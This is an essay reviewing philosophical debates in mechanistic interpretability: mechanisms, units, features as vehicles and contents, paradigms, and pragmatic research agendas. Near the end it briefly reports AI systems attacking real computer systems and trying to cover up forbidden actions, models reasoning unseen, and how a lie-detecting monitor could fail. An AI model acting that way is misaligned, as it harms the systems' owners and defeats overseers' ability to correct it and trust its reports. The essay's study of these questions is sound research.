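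Rabiza also considers whether a neural network can be a mechanism. A network is a mathematical description, and the computer running it usually has no physical part for each neuron, so a strict mechanist might want an explanation that includes the hardware. Rabiza replies that we can treat an account of the network as a mechanism sketch that deliberately leaves out the hardware. We can also treat the network as a functional mechanism, with parts defined by what they do. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that exists only on paper, has parts in this sense, such as a tape and a device that reads it.

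These replies seem sufficient for most purposes. Researchers who ablate a neuron change numbers in a running computer, which changes the output. The hardware matters for other phenomena, such as how quickly the model answers. However, the lack of physical parts makes it harder to choose units. Biochemists could isolate a sodium channel, but no physical boundary favours neurons, directions or pieces of weights over one another. They are all numbers that a researcher can read and change.

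### Four properties and a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks, which must have four properties:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, not a larger system that combines it with tools or other models.
- Ontic: the explanation refers to things that really exist. Saying that the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails this test, because there is no aether.
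- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to real things but fails this test.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show that the explanation is wrong.

The third property is very demanding. Attribution graphs have gaps wherever they contain error terms, and the first account of modular addition didn't explain how the middle layer multiplied. Taken literally, the definition would exclude both, along with most other results in the field. It works better as a description of what researchers aim for, like Salmon completeness.

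The second property raises the problem of units, since researchers have to decide whether neurons, directions or something else are the real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Researchers' own explanations are "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that they match it. More formally, an explanation must give activations for each layer, and it is faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that these match the network's own, whereas behavioural faithfulness only requires the same outputs.

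For example, the Clock formula was behaviourally faithful to one network that does modular addition, since it fitted the network's outputs very well. But the algorithm behind the formula was probably not explanatorily faithful, because the disc that researchers found in networks of the same kind counts against the Clock algorithm.

Explanatory faithfulness can rule out some algorithms, but it doesn't determine which units to use. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1. We can describe this as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), which treats the neurons as units, or as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), which uses two other directions. Both descriptions give the same activations, so they are equally faithful. Two autoencoders that learn different directions but reconstruct a layer equally well are also equally faithful.

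Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science to support the claim that researchers can find real parts. According to that argument, a theory's success in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theory were far from true. Similarly, they think we have reason to believe an explanation of a network if it predicts each layer's activations very well and interventions confirm that those activations represent something.

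The argument depends on the assumption that false explanations rarely succeed, but in interpretability they sometimes do. For example, Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps did well even in networks with random weights. Researchers therefore need to check how well a false explanation would do on the same test before treating success as evidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that the field rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of such an intelligence's important behaviour. The class is meant to group intelligences that could understand one another, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work.

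If the principle is false, networks may depend on "alien concepts" that people could not grasp even with good explanations and tools. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect this, because scientists have often invented concepts for unfamiliar subjects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, but they think the field would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak version were false.

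The principle would be hard to test at present. Researchers have worked out how networks add on a circle, but they already knew the mathematics. When they fail to understand a network, it may be using an alien concept, or they may have chosen the wrong units or given up too soon. Until someone defines the complexity class and specifies how much counts as "most", the principle will not be falsifiable in the way that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be.

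### What counts as a wrong decomposition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the ur-explanation is unique, but they accept that the best explanation for a person depends on their concepts and goals. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Researchers also bring assumptions to their methods, as when anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features correspond to directions and that few are active at once.

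Williams and colleagues go further, rejecting the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study mechanisms within mechanisms. Scientists explaining how a brain region works can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple activity, while those studying ion channels try to explain the firing itself. Neither level is more real, and scientists choose between them according to their goals. On this view, feature splitting need not be a fault, because dictionaries of different sizes may describe the network at different levels of detail.

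This works well for base64 text, where the features for letters and digits are finer divisions of a general feature. It doesn't work for absorption, which can produce a feature for words that start with L, except "lion". That feature is neither a coarser nor a finer version of the feature for all words that start with L, and it's hard to think of a purpose that would justify the exception.

Williams and colleagues suggest judging decompositions by how useful they are for prediction and control. By that standard, a decomposition can be wrong because it leads to false predictions. Someone who believed that the model uses the "L except lion" feature to store first letters would expect the model to make mistakes about the first letter of "lion". A decomposition can also be accurate but nearly useless, like Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons.

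The best units for predicting a model's behaviour can differ from the best units for controlling it. Researchers could change Pythia-1B's verbs by using the unit that linked them to gender, but anyone who assumed that the model normally chooses verbs this way would make bad predictions about its behaviour on ordinary English. If the aim is a mechanistic explanation, predicting normal operation has to matter more than control. Researchers' purposes determine what a decomposition should explain, but whether the explanation is correct depends on the network.

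### Vehicles and contents

Williams and colleagues recommend separating the two meanings of "feature" with the terms philosophers use for representations, "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is whatever inside the system does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what the vehicle represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

The dispute over a network's units is mainly about vehicles, the structures that carry content, whereas the labels researchers give to features describe the content itself. Two autoencoders might both have a feature for legal citations but assign it different directions, in which case the two features would have the same content but different vehicles.

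It can also be unclear what a vehicle represents. A direction that is active on pictures of cats might represent cats or anything cat-shaped. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to decide whether a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: someone can predict from the activations whether the input has the property.
- Use: removing the information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
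- Misrepresentation: adding the information to the activations for an input without the property makes the model more likely to treat the input as having it.

The supposed unit for carrying a 1 in Llama 3.1 8B shows why all three criteria matter. It did well on the first and third, but the evidence for the second, that the model uses the unit, was weak.

Research on whether language models have beliefs has followed a similar course. Several groups could predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and one described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the methods did not work well on new kinds of sentence. They also argued that a state is a belief only if the model uses it to guide its behavior. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to see whether the model's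 outputs changed appropriately.

Philosophers have also helped to recharacterise introspection. Early studies measured only how accurately models described themselves. Robert Long pointed out that a model has a lot of information about systems like itself, so it could describe itself accurately without access to its own states. Researchers then tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

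In a later experiment, Anthropic researchers altered a model's internal states to see whether it would notice. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued that the results showed a model could tell something had changed, but not that it had direct access to what the change was. The term "introspection" had come to cover several phenomena, which might have different mechanisms.

### Whether mechanisms should come before features

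In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) traces many of mechanistic interpretability's problems to the lack of a good definition of a feature. People often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share a set of concepts, methods and standards. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists work within a paradigm until they accumulate too many anomalies. Their field then enters a crisis and may adopt a new paradigm.

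Sharkey argues that interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind using networks of simple units. Researchers in both fields already held that representations can be spread across many neurons, and neuroscientists had long disabled parts of brains to see what would change.

Sharkey distinguishes two waves of research within this paradigm. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for interpretable neurons and were troubled by polysemantic ones. From 2022, they turned to superposition and sparse autoencoders. Sharkey thinks this second wave entered a crisis in 2025. The anomalies include splitting, absorption, features that need several dimensions but have no clear boundaries, and representations that seem to span several layers. Attempts to use dictionary features for practical tasks have also had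 mixed results.

Sharkey suggests reversing the order of definition, so that researchers first identify the network's mechanisms by parameter decomposition and then define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey uses "mechanism" to mean a piece of the weights with a particular role, which philosophers would usually call a part of a mechanism. The word "feature" then refers to a content, not a vehicle.

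The advantage of this approach is that the number of features depends on what the network does with the activations, not on a sparsity penalty. In the earlier base64 example, letters produced the activations (4, 3) and digits produced (4, −3), and an autoencoder with room for two features split them. If a piece of the next layer uses only the first number, it receives 4 for both letters and digits, so base64 text is one feature. If another piece uses only positive values of the second number, it responds only to letters, which are then a second feature.

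Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that one could make much the same case for "activation decomposition" by changing a few words. The field already decomposes activations, and Shai asked why decomposing parameters should be so different. Shai also suspected that researchers who call features fundamental often assume that a real feature must matter to the network's mechanisms. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition was not yet a new paradigm and would naturally resemble the approach whose problems it was meant to solve, but expected the method to make ideas such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

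Shai is right that, in the base64 example, someone could get the same two features from the activations by choosing directions according to what the next layer reads. The important change is to ask what the network uses, which researchers can do with either activations or weights. Later results from Bushnaq and colleagues partly support this. Their weight components outperformed transcoders when each method used its standard training, but not when both were trained on the same objective.

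Sharkey's stronger argument is that the pieces must add up to the original weights, which should limit how finely they split. Bushnaq and colleagues' results also support this, since the number of pieces in use stayed nearly constant when the researchers allowed more. But different sets of pieces can have the same sum, so researchers need other criteria to choose between them. Another commenter pointed out that researchers might explain many small pieces and be left with a large one they couldn't explain.

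Sharkey accepts that interpretability may look pre-paradigmatic to someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning, but doubts that the label makes much difference to what researchers should do. In the same discussion, a commenter suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". That seems fair, but it leaves open whether the field can explain anything. Geneticists explained patterns of inheritance before they knew what a gene was, though their explanations were limited.

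### The choice of unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues think researchers can begin without agreeing on a unit. They set out six principles, numbered from zero, which researchers can apply repeatedly and in any order. The table applies them to the circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose between the names "Mary" and "John".

| Principle | What researchers should do | Example from the GPT-2 circuit |
|---|---|---|
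| 0 | Ask how much a result depends on the way they measured it | Faithfulness ranged from below zero to over 100 per cent, depending on the method |
| 1 | Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | There is one circuit if the units are heads, but at least two if they are signals |
| 2 | Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses | A direction seemed to carry the signal in a layer that contributes little to the task |
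| 3 | Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does | The circuit's heads mattered, but the rule they were supposed to follow did not cover sentences with two repeated names |
| 4 | Work out how the parts' roles depend on one another | Other heads copied the names after researchers removed the main ones |
| 5 | Look for what stays the same under different conditions, and reconsider the unit | The heads stayed the same when Mary's name was repeated, but the connections changed |

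Hu and colleagues illustrate several of the principles with neuroscience. For the second, they cite research showing that scientists can use activity in many parts of the human visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but that only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

Songbirds illustrate the third. Suddenly silencing a particular region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but a bird whose region is permanently destroyed recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, which makes the silenced region seem more essential to singing than it is.

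An example of the fourth principle comes from a mouse brain region that prepares movements and has a left and a right half. When researchers briefly silenced one half while the mouse was waiting to move, activity in that half quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently, either half can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one half at a time, they might have concluded that neither was important.

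This view fits the history of biology best of those considered here. Researchers choose units provisionally, then test them at neighbouring levels. They check whether the rest of the population carries the same information as a selective neuron, or whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour when they have found a pattern across a population. They also have to state the explanandum precisely enough to know what kind of organisation to look for.

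The fifth principle needs care because a description can be stable just because it contains little information. "The model outputs the name that wasn't repeated" is true of every model that does the task correctly, whatever its parts, but only restates the phenomenon. Results also depend on which conditions researchers choose to change. The best description would stay the same under many conditions and still predict what happens when someone changes a part.

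### Whether networks are too complex

Some critics think large networks are too complex for mechanistic explanation. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights, and nobody could examine them one at a time. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns involving many weights, and that the same pattern often recurs, as in curve detectors with different orientations. Software can do some of the work, and an explanation can be useful without covering every weight.

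Williams and colleagues respond to a related charge that the field is "reductionist", for which they cite a 2025 article by Hendrycks and Hiscott. They answer that mechanists don't have to treat lower levels as more important or more real than higher ones. A researcher could explain a model in terms of large components and leave their inner workings for later.

This answers the charge of reductionism, but there may be no level at which a network has few enough parts for a person to follow. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted that a map of components would help when the components are as small and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers have since found better units, such as circuits and dictionary features. But there are still many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model used about 10,000 pieces, and GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many weights as that model.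 People may be able to follow how such models produce particular answers, but perhaps not how the whole network works.

Kästner and Crook say that we can find out how decomposable a network is only by trying to decompose it, and that the answer will be a matter of degree. They are more optimistic about networks than about brains because researchers can read all of a network's weights and run any experiment they like. But Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their microprocessor and still got misleading results.

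### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

While this debate continues, two leading research teams have changed how they choose their work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of them, at Google DeepMind, moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now tries to solve problems that suit its skills and bear directly on whether advanced AI turns out well, and it measures progress by experiment.

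Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

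One of Lindsey's reasons for urgency is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people may miss problems if they read only what a model writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do so. Someone could accept these reasons and still believe that researchers will eventually be able to decompose a network completely.

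Some interpretability research may be useful without explaining a mechanism. An investigator who finds out which instruction led a model to misbehave has given a causal history of the misbehavior without needing a list of the model's parts. A monitor that reads activations could be useful before anyone understands the mechanism behind its readings, just as people used thermometers long before they knew that heat was the motion of molecules.

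Knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge when a useful tool will stop working. For example, a monitor might use one direction in a model's activations to detect lies, and catch 95 out of 100 in a test. If most of the lies in the test were long, the direction might be tracking length, in which case the monitor would miss short lies. Researchers couldn't tell this from the test score. If they had traced how the model produces lies and found that it uses this direction to do so, they would have more reason to rely on the monitor in new situations.

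Kästner and Crook use the image model CLIP to illustrate what mechanistic knowledge can offer. CLIP could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone". They say ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words, which explained the mistake and made it easy to predict how the model would react to other labels.
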